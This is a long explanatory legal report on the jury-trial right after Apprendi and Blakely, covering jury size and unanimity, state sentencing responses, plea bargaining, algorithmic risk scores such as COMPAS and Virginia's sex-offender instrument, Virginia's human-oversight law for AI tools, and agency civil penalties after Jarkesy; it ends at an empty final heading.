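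Breyer thought the jury protection could hurt defendants. If drug quantity becomes part of the crime, a defendant may have to tell a single jury that he sold no cocaine, and that if he did, it was no more than 500 grams. Scalia answered that defendants could waive the right. They could plead guilty to the basic crime and have a judge find the rest, or go to trial and leave only the aggravating facts to the judge. Breyer replied that states do not have to offer this choice. Scalia agreed, but saw no obvious reason for them to refuse.

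### The judgment of neighbours

A jury might also decide whether it would be right to punish this person in this way. According to Gertner, American juries in the colonial period came close to doing so. Many crimes carried the death penalty, so jurors knew what a guilty verdict meant, and they could spare the defendant by acquitting or by what Blackstone called "pious perjury". In many places they could decide questions of law as well as fact, though historians disagree about how often they did.

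This role conflicts with the uniformity that O'Connor wanted. She credited Washington's guidelines with substantially reducing racial disparities over twenty years. The unjustified disparities that remained were mostly in special sentences for first-time offenders and some sex offenders, where judges still had discretion that no court could review. She expected *Blakely* to push legislatures back towards that kind of discretion. Rachel Barkow, a law professor whom Gertner quotes, sees less value in consistency. Barkow argues that if the goal were to apply the law rigidly and predictably, nobody would have given juries the power to acquit without review.

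The historical evidence is less one-sided than Barkow suggests. Gertner notes that colonial jurors came from a narrow group of white men with property, who were much more likely to be neighbours of some defendants than of others.

The larger problem is that modern jurors don't have the information their predecessors had. Courts don't even tell them about mandatory sentences. Gertner describes a federal case in which several jurors were distressed to learn that their verdict carried a five-year minimum sentence. She argues that courts should tell juries about these sentences. The trial judge in that case took a similar view, but an appeals court vacated his decision.

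Community judgment is a weak explanation of the Apprendi rule as courts apply it. Jurors who find that a kidnapper was deliberately cruel may not know whether their answer will add three months or thirty years to the sentence. They still exercise some moral judgment, because "cruelty" isn't a purely factual term like "53 grams", and twelve people from the area may be as well placed as a judge to say what counts as cruel.

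Bibas, who became a federal appeals judge, regrets the loss of the moral side of sentencing. The sentences he reviews seem routine to him, with judges ticking boxes, and too often they look as if a computer had imposed them. He would like more of the face-to-face judgment that the Framers valued, but he is unsure that *Apprendi* can restore it when so few cases reach a jury.

### Seven features of the check

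Control of state power is the best supported of the four accounts, and it suggests which parts of a jury trial matter most. Jurors are outsiders, they are independent of the accuser, they hear both sides, they apply a high standard of proof, they must be unanimous, they deliberate as a group, and their acquittals stand. The support for these features varies in kind:

- Jurors hold no permanent office and have no career in the court. The case for using outsiders comes mostly from experience with courts like those that enforced the Stamp Act. It shows why people wanted jurors, but not how much better jurors did.
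- Independence means that the accuser can't punish jurors for their verdict. Rose tells the story of William Penn, the Quaker who later founded Pennsylvania, whom London authorities tried in 1670 for illegal speech and assembly. When the jurors would not convict him, the judge locked them up for three days and nights and denied them food. They still refused, and the case led England to stop punishing jurors for their verdicts.
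- Hearing both sides lets the defendant attack the evidence. Rose's example is Sir Walter Raleigh, whom an English court convicted of treason in 1603 on second-hand accounts from witnesses he could not question. By 1640, English law had settled that defendants could confront the witnesses against them.
- The high standard of proof rests on the reason *Apprendi* gave, the harm of a mistaken punishment. A judge could apply it too, so it is not a reason for having a jury, but a jury without it would be a weaker check.
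- An acquittal ends the case. The prosecutor cannot appeal, and the Constitution bars a second prosecution for the same offence. If the state could keep asking new juries until one agreed, the first jury's refusal would only cause a delay.

All of these except the standard of proof concern who can block the state as much as who can best discover the truth. Unanimity and group deliberation are more contested, and both have recently come before the Supreme Court.

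### Unanimity after Ramos

For decades, Louisiana and Oregon allowed convictions even when some jurors disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in a 1972 decision. The Court in effect overturned that decision in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020). In *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, Sherman (2026) connects the change to the Court's renewed emphasis on the original understanding of the Constitution.

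The history of the old unanimity rule was fairly clear. *Brief for Petitioner* (Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues, 2026) quotes *Ramos*: "A verdict, taken from eleven, was no verdict at all."

Requiring unanimity also has a practical benefit, because jurors who favor conviction must persuade the rest. If ten votes out of twelve were enough, ten jurors who agreed at the outset could convict without answering the other two. Unanimity also fits the standard of proof, since it would be odd to call a case proved beyond a reasonable doubt when two of the twelve jurors still had a reasonable doubt. However, a single unreasonable juror can block a conviction, at least until a new trial.

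### Six jurors or twelve

The number twelve is harder to defend on practical grounds, because nobody would expect a jury of eleven to behave very differently. A jury of six is a bigger change. Florida uses six jurors in all criminal cases except death penalty cases, and according to Sherman, Arizona, Connecticut, Indiana, Massachusetts and Utah use six in some cases. The Supreme Court approved Florida's practice 7–1 in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), a different case from the *Williams* decision about judges' discretion.

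Hamed Kian, the chiropractor now challenging that decision, faced up to five years in prison on each of five counts. He received one year in prison and five years of probation, according to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court Might Fix Something for Once*.

His lawyers argue first from history. Gorsuch has written that by 1791, when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment, English law had required twelve jurors for nearly four centuries. When Virginia debated the Constitution, its governor said there was no suspicion that anyone would think fewer than twelve sufficient. Against this, a Florida District Court of Appeal (2024) stressed that the amendment's drafters removed a phrase guaranteeing the "accustomed requisites" of jury trial. That is some evidence that they did not want to fix every traditional detail. But the deletion also seems to count against unanimity, which the Supreme Court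 required anyway.

In *Williams*, the Court had set history aside and asked whether six jurors could perform the same functions as twelve. It listed five functions: representing the community, deliberating effectively, protecting jurors in the minority from too much pressure, finding facts reliably and reaching sound verdicts. It thought the difference in representation was likely to be negligible.

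Some simple arithmetic shows otherwise. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, consider a population that is 90% white and 10% Black. If a court picks jurors at random, the chance that all of them are white is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for each juror:

- With six jurors, 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so 47% of juries have at least one Black member.
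- With twelve jurors, 0.9¹² is about 0.28, so 72% do.

The same calculation applies to any minority, including people who hold an unusual view of the evidence. Real juries aren't random samples, because lawyers can remove some candidates, but the brief describes a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, that found a similar pattern. Black people made up 25% of the jury pool. Only 2.1% of the twelve-person juries had no Black member, compared with 28.1% of the six-person juries. Random selection from that pool would have produced about 3% and 18%, so the six-person juries lacked a Black member more often than chance would predict.

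Calabresi and colleagues report that twelve-person juries deliberate longer, raise more issues, disagree more vigorously and remember the evidence more accurately than six-person juries, which share speaking time more evenly. The brief supports Kian, and its signatories include some of the researchers whose studies it cites, so it is not a neutral review. Still, the sampling argument is purely mathematical, and the findings about deliberation are what one would expect from a larger group. Better recall should help jurors find facts, though it does not directly show that their verdicts are more often correct.

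The Court accepted part of this criticism in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), where it cited research suggesting that smaller juries find facts less accurately and set the minimum at six jurors without overruling *Williams*. *The Case for Overturning Williams* (Smith and Saks, 2008) concluded that this left no sound legal basis for determining how small a jury can be.

Florida's main practical argument is that it has relied on *Williams* for more than fifty years. It warned the Court that overruling *Williams* would endanger thousands of convictions in six states. The Washington Times (2026), citing the state's filing, reports that more than 5,000 convictions by six-person juries are on appeal. Kian's lawyers reply that *Ramos* also put convictions at risk, and that the Court did not let this outweigh the jury right.

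The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) lists oral argument for 13 January 2027, and the justices have not yet decided the case. If they follow *Ramos*, they could require twelve jurors on historical grounds, without deciding whether twelve people find facts better than six.

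## Did the rule put more facts before juries in practice?

Dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Blakely*, Justice O'Connor predicted that legislatures would not pay for the extra jury trials and would "either trim or eliminate altogether" their binding ranges, giving judges more discretion. Scalia replied that she had no evidence for this. His only evidence came from Kansas, whose highest court had applied *Apprendi* to the state's binding ranges in 2001. The Kansas legislature responded by keeping the ranges and having juries find the aggravating facts.

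One state was limited evidence, and the results since then have been mixed. The federal system and some states gave up binding ranges. According to *Handling Aggravating Facts After Blakely* (King, 2021), Kansas, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Washington kept them, and Alabama adopted some for property crimes in 2013. But even in the five states that kept their ranges, juries rarely decide aggravating facts.

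There are four main ways to avoid a jury finding. The sentencing range can become advisory, the legislature can widen it, state courts can interpret the Apprendi rule as not covering certain sentence increases, and the defendant can admit the fact or waive the right.

### Making the range advisory

Until 2005, federal sentencing guidelines were binding. A federal jury found a man named Booker guilty of possessing at least 50 grams of cocaine base with intent to distribute it. According to FindLaw's *When, If Ever, Can Facts Found by Judges Lengthen Criminal Sentences*, the judge then found that he had possessed at least 658.5 grams and had lied at trial, and sentenced him to 30 years partly for those reasons.

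In *United States v. Booker* (2005), five justices held that the Apprendi rule applied to the federal sentencing guidelines. A different group of five chose the remedy. They could have required juries to find the extra facts, but they instead struck down the statute that made the guidelines binding (Wool, 2005, *Beyond Blakely*). The guidelines are now advisory, so federal judges must consider them but may depart from them. The justices based this remedy on what they thought Congress would have wanted, so states remained free to use juries instead.

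Advisory guidelines satisfy the rule because a judge can go above the recommended range without finding any further fact. Booker successfully argued that a judge should not have found the facts that raised his sentence, so it is a little strange that the remedy lets judges keep finding such facts as long as they affect only the recommended range.

A range called advisory can also bind judges in practice. Scalia pointed out that the guidelines would be as binding as before if appeals courts reversed every judge who rejected them. The Court told appeals courts to ask only whether a sentence is reasonable. Wool thought that requiring a judge to give reasons did not by itself make a range binding, but he found little in *Booker* to show states exactly when a range becomes binding.

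Tennessee switched to advisory ranges for much the reason O'Connor had expected. King cites a governor's task force there that warned jury fact-finding could lengthen jurors' service, take up court time and give prosecutors and public defenders more work.

### Blakely's 90 months under three systems

Ralph Blakely's case shows how much the kind of sentencing range matters. Suppose that in each of these systems he pleads guilty to the same kidnapping, does not admit deliberate cruelty, and receives 90 months because the judge thinks he was cruel.

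| System | What the law says about his sentence | Does a jury have to find cruelty? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding range | 49 to 53 months, or up to 120 if there is an aggravating fact | Yes |
| Advisory range | 49 to 53 months recommended, 120 the limit | No |
| No range | Anything from 0 to 120 months | No |

Under the advisory range, the judge would have to consider the recommendation of 49 to 53 months and explain the departure, and Blakely could argue on appeal that 90 months was unreasonable. That gives him some protection he would lack under a plain limit of 120 months. But in both systems the judge can find the cruelty without a jury.

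Even in a state with binding ranges, a case like Blakely's may end without anyone deciding whether the defendant was cruel. Of the five states King studied, only Kansas now allows judges to go above the range on their own initiative, as Blakely's judge did. Washington's sentencing commission opposed giving judges this power, partly because they often know too little about a case before a guilty plea and partly because it would intrude on the prosecutor's role. If Blakely's case arose in Washington today and the prosecutor again asked for no more than 53 months, the judge could not go higher, and no jury would hear about the cruelty.

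### Widening the range

A legislature can keep its sentencing ranges binding and still need fewer jury findings by widening the ranges. Minnesota did this in 2005. Its guidelines give a fixed sentence for each combination of crime and criminal record, and the legislature let judges go 15 percent below or 20 percent above it without a further finding. If the fixed sentence is 50 months, a judge can now give 60 because the crime was unusually cruel, without a jury finding that it was.

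According to a report by Minnesota's sentencing commission that King cites, the share of sentences longer than the range allowed fell from 6 to 3 percent after *Blakely* and the change. Some of the decline may have come from prosecutors asking for fewer long sentences once they had to prove more, but the figure doesn't show how much.

California went further by removing the need for a finding. Its law gave most serious crimes a lower, a middle and an upper term, and a judge could choose the upper term only after finding an aggravating fact. In *Cunningham v. California* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the middle term was therefore the maximum without a jury finding. The legislature responded that year by letting judges choose any of the three terms without finding an aggravating fact. The upper term stayed the same length, but defendants were no longer entitled to the middle term or less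 when no such fact was found.

California's legislature returned to jury findings with Senate Bill 567 in 2021, after avoiding them for 14 years. A judge there again needs an aggravating fact to impose more than the middle term. The defendant must admit the fact, or the prosecutor must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt to a jury, or to a judge if the defendant has waived the jury. Prior convictions remain an exception.

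### Exempting some increases

State courts have also read the Apprendi rule narrowly. In Kansas, the binding range for a less serious crime may be probation, which means supervision in the community instead of prison. The Kansas Supreme Court held in 2002 that the rule does not apply when a judge sends a defendant in that range to prison, even though prison is above the range. It reasoned that probation is an "act of grace" and that prison only changes where the state supervises someone. Minnesota and Oregon require a jury for the same increase.

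King calls the Kansas position tenuous, and she seems right. *Alleyne* applied the rule to facts that raise the minimum sentence, and a fact that replaces probation with prison does at least that much.

The states disagree about other increases too:

- Minnesota's highest court lets a judge decide whether the facts a jury found, or the defendant admitted, amount to "particular cruelty". Kansas, Oregon and Washington put similar questions to juries.
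- Minnesota and Washington have treated committing a crime while under supervision, such as probation, as part of a criminal record, which a judge can find. North Carolina and Oregon require a jury finding.
- Kansas and Oregon had not required a jury for longer terms of probation when King wrote. Minnesota had just decided to, over objections from a minority of its sentencing commission about the cost of the new trials.

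Some of these exemptions may not survive. King wrote before *Erlinger* confirmed how narrow the exception for prior convictions is, and a finding that someone was on probation on a particular day is hard to fit within that exception.

Legislatures can also take crimes out of the guidelines and punish them under separate laws. The Apprendi rule still applies to those laws, but the change makes the guidelines look less burdensome than they are. In 2018, special rules covered an estimated 45 percent of Kansas prison sentences, and the state counted none of those sentences as above the guidelines.

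### What happened in the states that kept binding ranges

King, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, obtained data from courts and sentencing commissions in all five states and read the court dockets in more than 2,200 cases. She counted "upward departures", meaning sentences longer than the presumptive range or of a more severe kind. Her data cover 2010 to 2017, except in Oregon, where they cover only 2016 and 2017.

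| State | Adult felony sentences | Upward departures | Share of sentences | Upward departures after a trial | Defendant clearly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 91,840 | 799 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 69.2%* |
| Minnesota | 127,530 | 5,620 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 74.9% |
| North Carolina | 235,551 | 8,033 | 3.4% | 4.0% | not available |
| Oregon | 53,441 | 4,946 | 9.3% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Washington | 191,863 | 3,942 | 2.1% | 13.2% | 78.3% |

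*Longer terms only.

These percentages imply roughly 1,200 trials among about 23,000 upward departures, out of some 700,000 felony sentences. The columns on agreement leave out pleas where King could not tell the defendant's position, and she thinks they understate how often defendants agreed.

Trials were about as rare in cases with upward departures as in other felony cases, except in Washington, where 13.2 percent of upward departures followed a trial, compared with 5.3 percent of felony convictions generally. Even there, nearly seven in eight defendants who received upward departures had pleaded guilty.

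The trials in the table are also about guilt, and a defendant convicted at one can still admit the aggravating fact or ask a judge to decide it. In Minnesota, about one in four defendants who received an upward departure after a trial did not contest the departure.

The clearest count comes from Kansas, the state Scalia had relied on. Kansas exempted departures that imposed prison in place of probation, so only 135 of its 799 upward departures carried a right to a jury finding, about 17 a year. Of those 135, 18 followed a jury conviction. In 15 of the 18, the jury found the aggravating fact in a separate phase after its guilty verdict. In the other three, one jury considered guilt and the aggravating fact in a single trial, one defendant left the aggravating fact to a judge, and one defendant agreed to the sentence after the verdict.

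So Kansas juries made about two such findings a year that led to longer sentences. Before 2001, judges made all of them. Kansas's experience shows that a state can run the system without overwhelming its courts, but the state used juries for too few facts for us to judge how heavy the burden would be if they decided every disputed one.

Breyer had expected this in his *Blakely* dissent, where he wrote that the Court could require a second jury decision only because it knew that more than 90 percent of defendants would not have even one trial. He did not see how the Constitution could require a system that works only if hardly anyone uses it. Scalia answered that the Sixth Amendment guarantees the right to a jury trial, not a particular number of trials.

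Scalia's answer is a fair defense of the right, since a defendant can value a right without using it. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants the rule to ensure that juries check the facts behind long sentences. More than 90 percent of federal defendants plead guilty, so in most federal cases no jury checks the facts.

### Why defendants agree to longer sentences

King found that a sentence above the range often reflects a plea bargain rather than an unusually bad crime, and that the bargain is often more lenient than the alternative.

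Many defendants preferred jail to probation. Someone who has already spent four months in jail waiting for his case to end may gladly accept a four-month sentence because he can go home that day, while probation might mean years of supervision. The jail term counts as an upward departure even though the defendant requested it. In Oregon, 99 percent of the defendants whose position King could determine had agreed to jail or prison instead of probation, and nearly all the terms were six months or less.

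Other Oregon defendants faced a mandatory prison term for a property crime. The prosecutor would agree to probation if the defendant accepted that breaking its conditions would mean a longer prison term than the range allowed. An Oregon judge told King and a colleague, for an earlier study, that the defendants all think they can manage probation, while the prosecutor expects them to fail.

Defendants also accepted upward departures in exchange for less serious charges. One Oregon lawyer said the two sides would "pick the correct sentence and engineer backwards". Some court records described the agreed range as false.

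Nobody has much reason to check whether the facts in these bargains are true. A judge who accepts the agreement clears a case quickly and faces little risk of reversal. Oregon law bars appeals courts from reviewing a sentence both sides agreed to. In Oregon and Washington, judges seldom get an independent report on the crime before sentencing. Some aggravating facts, such as a "lack of remorse", are also vague enough to fit many cases.

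Bargains like these were common before *Blakely*. Breyer cited a 1992 estimate that the parties evaded the proper sentence in 20 to 35 percent of federal guilty pleas. The Apprendi rule did not create the practice, but it allows a defendant's admission to replace a jury finding, regardless of why the defendant made it.

### Did the rule strengthen prosecutors?

If so few defendants use the right, its main effect may be on plea bargains. Scholars disagreed about this effect from the start. In *Judicial Fact-Finding and Sentence Enhancements in a World of Guilty Pleas*, Bibas (2001) argued that *Apprendi* would hurt many of the defendants it was meant to help.

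His main example was Al, a federal drug defendant with one earlier felony conviction. The police caught Al with two kilos of cocaine, and the prosecutor said he was also responsible for 40 kilos found on his partners. Before *Apprendi*, Al could plead guilty, get a discount for accepting responsibility, and then dispute the 40 kilos in front of the sentencing judge. He would get 63 to 78 months if he won and 121 to 151 if he lost.

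After *Apprendi*, the larger amount is part of a more serious crime with a minimum of ten years. If Al wants to dispute that amount, he has to go to trial, and the prosecutor can then use his earlier conviction to raise the minimum to 20 years. Al pleads guilty to the larger amount, gets ten years, and never has a hearing about the 40 kilos.

King and Klein (2001), in *Apprendi and Plea Bargaining*, called this argument "dead wrong". A prosecutor who believed Al was responsible for all 42 kilos could have made the same threat before *Apprendi*, and probably would have. The only new leverage was the higher standard of proof, which helps the defendant. In their own example, Bill has no earlier convictions, and the evidence is strong for two kilos but weak for 40 more. Bill can offer to plead guilty to the two kilos and dare the prosecutor to prove the rest beyond a reasonable doubt, and a sensible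 prosecutor will take the offer.

They also doubted that many defendants had been in Al's position of pleading guilty without a deal and then fighting over the amount. In four years as a federal prosecutor, one of them had never seen a guilty plea without an agreement.

In *Apprendi and the Dynamics of Guilty Pleas*, Bibas (2001) replied that a hearing can affect a plea bargain even if it never happens. Prosecutors used to offer concessions to defendants who gave up a hearing before a judge, because defendants could realistically insist on one. A threat to demand a jury trial is less believable, because pleading guilty could cut a federal sentence by about 35 percent. He also doubted that courts would let a defendant plead guilty to a lesser crime that the prosecutor had not charged.

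Each side seems right about some defendants. Bill gains if the prosecutor's evidence is weak and he can accept the risk of a trial. Al gains nothing because he is afraid to use the right. Neither side had good data in 2001 on how many defendants were like Bill and how many were like Al.

*Shadows Cast by Jury Trial Rights on Federal Plea Bargaining Outcomes* (2020) concludes that the average federal defendant does not get the better plea bargains that strong jury rights should in theory bring. This is some evidence for Bibas's view, though it concerns jury rights in general and not only *Apprendi*.

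Prosecutors in Minnesota are supposed to give notice before seeking an upward departure. In King's later data from the state, only 10.5 percent of the cases with a notice ended in a departure. According to King, prosecutors mostly use the threat of a longer sentence to get a guilty plea and then drop the request, as they do with charges that carry mandatory minimum sentences.

The threat is somewhat weaker than a mandatory minimum, because a judge can still refuse the longer sentence after the jury has found the fact. King looked at trials where the prosecutor had given notice but the defendant did not get an upward departure, and could identify the reason in 81 of them. In 14, the judge declined to go above the range even though a judge or jury had found the aggravating fact. A jury had considered and rejected the fact in only one. More often, nobody had asked a jury or judge to decide whether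 the fact was present.

These figures show that prosecutors have a lot of power under the jury rule, but not whether they have more than they did before it. Finding out would require comparing similar plea bargains from before and after *Blakely*.

Kansas offers a partial test of Bibas's worry about lost hearings. The state allows the arrangement Scalia had suggested, in which a defendant pleads guilty to the basic crime and a judge decides any aggravating facts. Among Kansas defendants who pleaded guilty and received longer terms, 80.7 percent admitted the aggravating fact and a judge decided it for only 4.4 percent. King could not tell what happened in the remaining cases. Hearings were still available, but few of these defendants had one. Some may have had nothing to dispute, and others may have given up the hearing as part of a plea deal.

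Looking back after 20 years, Bibas wrote that the real contest for power is between judges and prosecutors. He asked whether *Apprendi* was "a ringing symbolic victory with little obvious payoff on the ground".

### When the jury says no

A defendant who does go to trial and wins on an aggravating fact may still get a longer sentence because of that fact. In *United States v. Watts* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to consider acquitted conduct, meaning the conduct behind a charge that the jury rejected. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Fact-Finding and Criminal Sentencing* explains the Court's reasoning that the longer sentence punishes only the crime of conviction, and that the judge considers the other conduct to decide how serious that crime was.

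The lower standard of proof at sentencing makes this possible. In Bill's case, the jury might find that the prosecutor had not proved the 40 extra kilos. The judge could then find that they were probably his and lengthen his sentence for the two kilos, up to the maximum for that crime. King and Klein conceded this, but pointed out that Bill would be no worse off than he was before *Apprendi*.

*Watts* came before *Apprendi* but is compatible with it, because *Watts* concerns only what a judge may consider when choosing a sentence within the range. In an extreme example from Bibas, an embezzler faces 0 to 20 years and the judge gives all 20 because he thinks the embezzler also committed a murder.

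In 2024, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, changed them so that conduct behind a federal acquittal can no longer raise the recommended range unless it also helps establish the crime of conviction. But the guidelines are only advisory, and judges can still consider acquitted conduct when they choose the actual sentence, so a federal judge who disagrees with the jury can give Bill a longer sentence than the guidelines recommend.

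## Does the jury right already limit the use of AI in punishment?

So far, the jury right hardly limits the use of AI in punishment. Judges can consider acquitted conduct when they choose a sentence within the legal range, and the same freedom lets them rely on a computer's prediction that the defendant will commit another crime. The Apprendi rule would matter only if a law made a longer sentence depend on that prediction.

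Courts already use such predictions. The American Bar Association magazine *Criminal Justice* (2026) treats whether to use AI as a question already settled in practice, and *Artificial Intelligence and Risk Assessments in Criminal Justice* (2025), a special issue of the Federal Sentencing Reporter, says that "the robots are here".

### Eric Loomis's risk scores

Probation and parole departments were the first to use risk scores, mainly to decide how closely to supervise people and what treatment to offer them. Judges began using the scores later. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a tool that the private company Northpointe had designed for the state's prison and probation staff.

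Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Those two crimes carried up to 17 and a half years in total. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, each on a scale of one to ten, for his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent crime. COMPAS calculates them from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three.

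The report included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor cited them anyway. When the judge refused probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed, claiming a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He argued that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe's method was secret, that using them denied him an individualized sentence, and that they improperly took gender into account. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

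The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges may consider the scores within certain limits and that other factors independently supported refusing probation. But Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices noted concerns about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race, and that Wisconsin had not calibrated the tool for its own population.

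The trial judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. That is weak evidence, because he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can rerun the hearing without them to check.

None of Loomis's due process arguments was about juries, and an argument under the Apprendi rule would have failed at step 2 because his plea allowed a sentence of up to 17 and a half years and he got 11. The judge had also decided that the prosecutor's account of the shooting fitted the facts better than Loomis's, and counted the shooting against him. If the judge could decide without a jury whether Loomis took part in a shooting, which is a question juries often answer, he could certainly consider a risk score.

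### Virginia's sex-offender instrument

Virginia ties its recommended sentences to a score more directly. The state's sentencing commission studied which people convicted of sex crimes were later rearrested for another sex crime or other crime against a person. It used the results to build a points system, which has been part of the sentencing guidelines since July 2001. If someone scores 28 or more, the guidelines always recommend prison and raise the top of the recommended range, but leave the bottom and midpoint unchanged.

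The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that the system was still in use in fiscal year 2025, with these increases. The last column applies them to a hypothetical range that would otherwise end at 60 months.

| Points | Increase in the top of the range | New top, if it was 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Under 28 | None | 60 months |
| 28 to 33 | 50% | 90 months |
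| 34 to 43 | 100% | 120 months |
| 44 or more | 300% | 240 months |

The four-fold increase based on a prediction does not require a jury, because the score changes only the recommended sentence. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission describes its guidelines as discretionary, so a judge could give the offender in the last row 240 months without any score, if the statute for the crime allows it.

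Judges do ignore the scores. In the 2025 fiscal year, 133 people sentenced under the guidelines for rape and sexual assault scored 28 or more, and judges used the added part of the range for only eight of them. Judges also went above the recommended range for about 42 of the 181 sexual assault offenders who scored too low for any increase.

Virginia also uses risk scores to keep people out of prison. Of the 4,225 drug, fraud and larceny offenders assessed that year, the instrument recommended 49% for an alternative to the usual jail or prison term, and judges gave one to just under half of that group. The Apprendi rule would probably not apply to this instrument even if its recommendations were binding, because judges may find facts that lower a sentence.

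### If the range were binding

If Virginia made its sex-crime ranges binding and kept the points system, an offender whose range ended at 60 months would be in Ralph Blakely's position. Even a 61-month sentence would then require a jury finding, an admission or a waiver.

The facts a jury had to find would depend on how the legislature wrote the law. If the law required a score of 44, the jurors would have to check the entries that produced it. If those entries were the offender's age, employment, relationship to the victim and earlier convictions, a judge could still find the convictions, but the prosecutor would have to prove the rest to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

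This would help an offender whose file wrongly listed him as unemployed, but not one whose file was accurate and whose score came from a bad formula. Jurors who agreed on the entries would have to report 44 points even if they thought the points predicted nothing. The Apprendi rule lets the legislature choose which facts raise a sentence, including foolish ones, so an offender who thought the formula was worthless would probably have to rely on due process, as Loomis did.

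Whoever sets the points and cut-offs would therefore have a lot of power over the sentence. In Virginia a public commission sets them, but COMPAS belongs to a company. *Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that existing laws let private actors exercise government power with limited public oversight, and calls for stronger statutes that would help judges understand and apply the scores.

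### Can a jury find a risk?

A legislature could skip the points and base the longer sentence on the risk itself, such as whether the offender is "likely to commit another sex crime". The state might then argue that a prediction is a judgment, not a fact, so the Apprendi rule does not apply. That argument seems weak, because a similar one failed in *Blakely*.

It is less clear how anyone would prove such a thing. Suppose an offender's score puts him in a group of whom 60% were later rearrested. The prosecutor can prove the 60% figure from records, but it describes other people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that COMPAS compares a person with a similar group and does not predict that person's own likelihood of reoffending. Jurors would have to decide whether this offender resembles the group, and he could give them reasons to think he doesn't.

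The standard of proof also matters, and a legislature can make a prediction much easier to prove by asking the jury about a defendant's risk instead of whether he will reoffend. A 60% chance that he will reoffend would satisfy the civil standard, but it could not leave a juror firmly convinced that he will. A juror could, however, be firmly convinced that his risk is above 50% while having no idea whether he will reoffend.

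In Texas death penalty cases, jurors already decide whether there is a probability that the defendant would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this system in *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), so courts can put a question about future risk to a jury, whether or not jurors can answer it well.

### Virginia's human decision-maker law

Virginia's House Bill 1642, passed in 2025, deals with AI in criminal justice without involving juries. Its sponsor, Cliff Hayes, said in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools and keep human judgment central to decisions about liberty. According to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), the governor sent the bill back with a recommendation on human oversight, and the law took effect on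 1 July 2025.

A provision in the Code of Virginia (2025) covers decisions from pretrial detention to sentencing and parole. The judge or other official responsible must make each decision, and nobody may make one "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law permits. The definition of an AI tool includes any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which probably covers software that calculates risk scores.

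Two Virginia General Assembly drafts had more specific wording that is not in the final law. One defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified person "reviews and approves" a tool's output before anyone uses it, which is close to human sign-off. The other said that the output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision.

A Virginia judge who reads a risk score, agrees with it and sentences accordingly therefore seems to comply with the law. The judge has made the decision, and the law does not require the judge to check the entries behind the score or have another reason for the sentence. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court was somewhat stricter about having another reason. It upheld the sentence because other factors supported it.

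The law has not stopped Virginia from developing new scores either. Another section of the Code of Virginia directs the sentencing commission to develop a risk instrument for all felony cases. In September 2025, two months after the law took effect, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) had a proposed risk assessment for fraud and larceny on its agenda.

### Fines from federal agencies

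The jury right has more effect on some fines. Federal agencies often hold their own hearings and impose civil penalties, which are fines that don't require a criminal conviction. The Apprendi rule doesn't cover these penalties, but the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in civil "Suits at common law".

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own hearings to impose penalties for securities fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Seventh Amendment applied because the penalties were meant to punish and the claim closely resembled an old common-law action for fraud. The Court also found that the claim fell outside the "public rights" exception, which has let agencies decide matters such as immigration, public benefits and patents without a jury.

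Two years later, the Supreme Court allowed an agency to do rather more than *Jarkesy* might suggest. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had decided that AT&T and Verizon failed to protect their customers' location data, and assessed penalties of about $57 million and $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued that they had a right to a jury. The Court ruled for the FCC by eight to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026).

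Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the companies had not been legally required to pay. If they had refused, the government would have had to sue and prove its case to a jury as though the FCC had "never found any facts at all". In the meantime, the FCC could not charge interest, seize property or hold the unpaid order against them. In *Jarkesy*, by contrast, the agency could take the money from a person's wages. Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but thought the result unfair to the companies, which had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to.

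Lawyers disagree about how much of *Jarkesy* this leaves intact. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) treats it as a correction to lower courts that had read *Jarkesy* too broadly, including one that relied on *Jarkesy* to block penalties over adulterated tobacco products. Its author works for an organisation that represented supporters of the FCC in the case. Another Notice & Comment post (2026) describes the ruling as a template agencies could use to regain control of decisions that *Jarkesy* seemed to take from them.

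### A fine set by a machine

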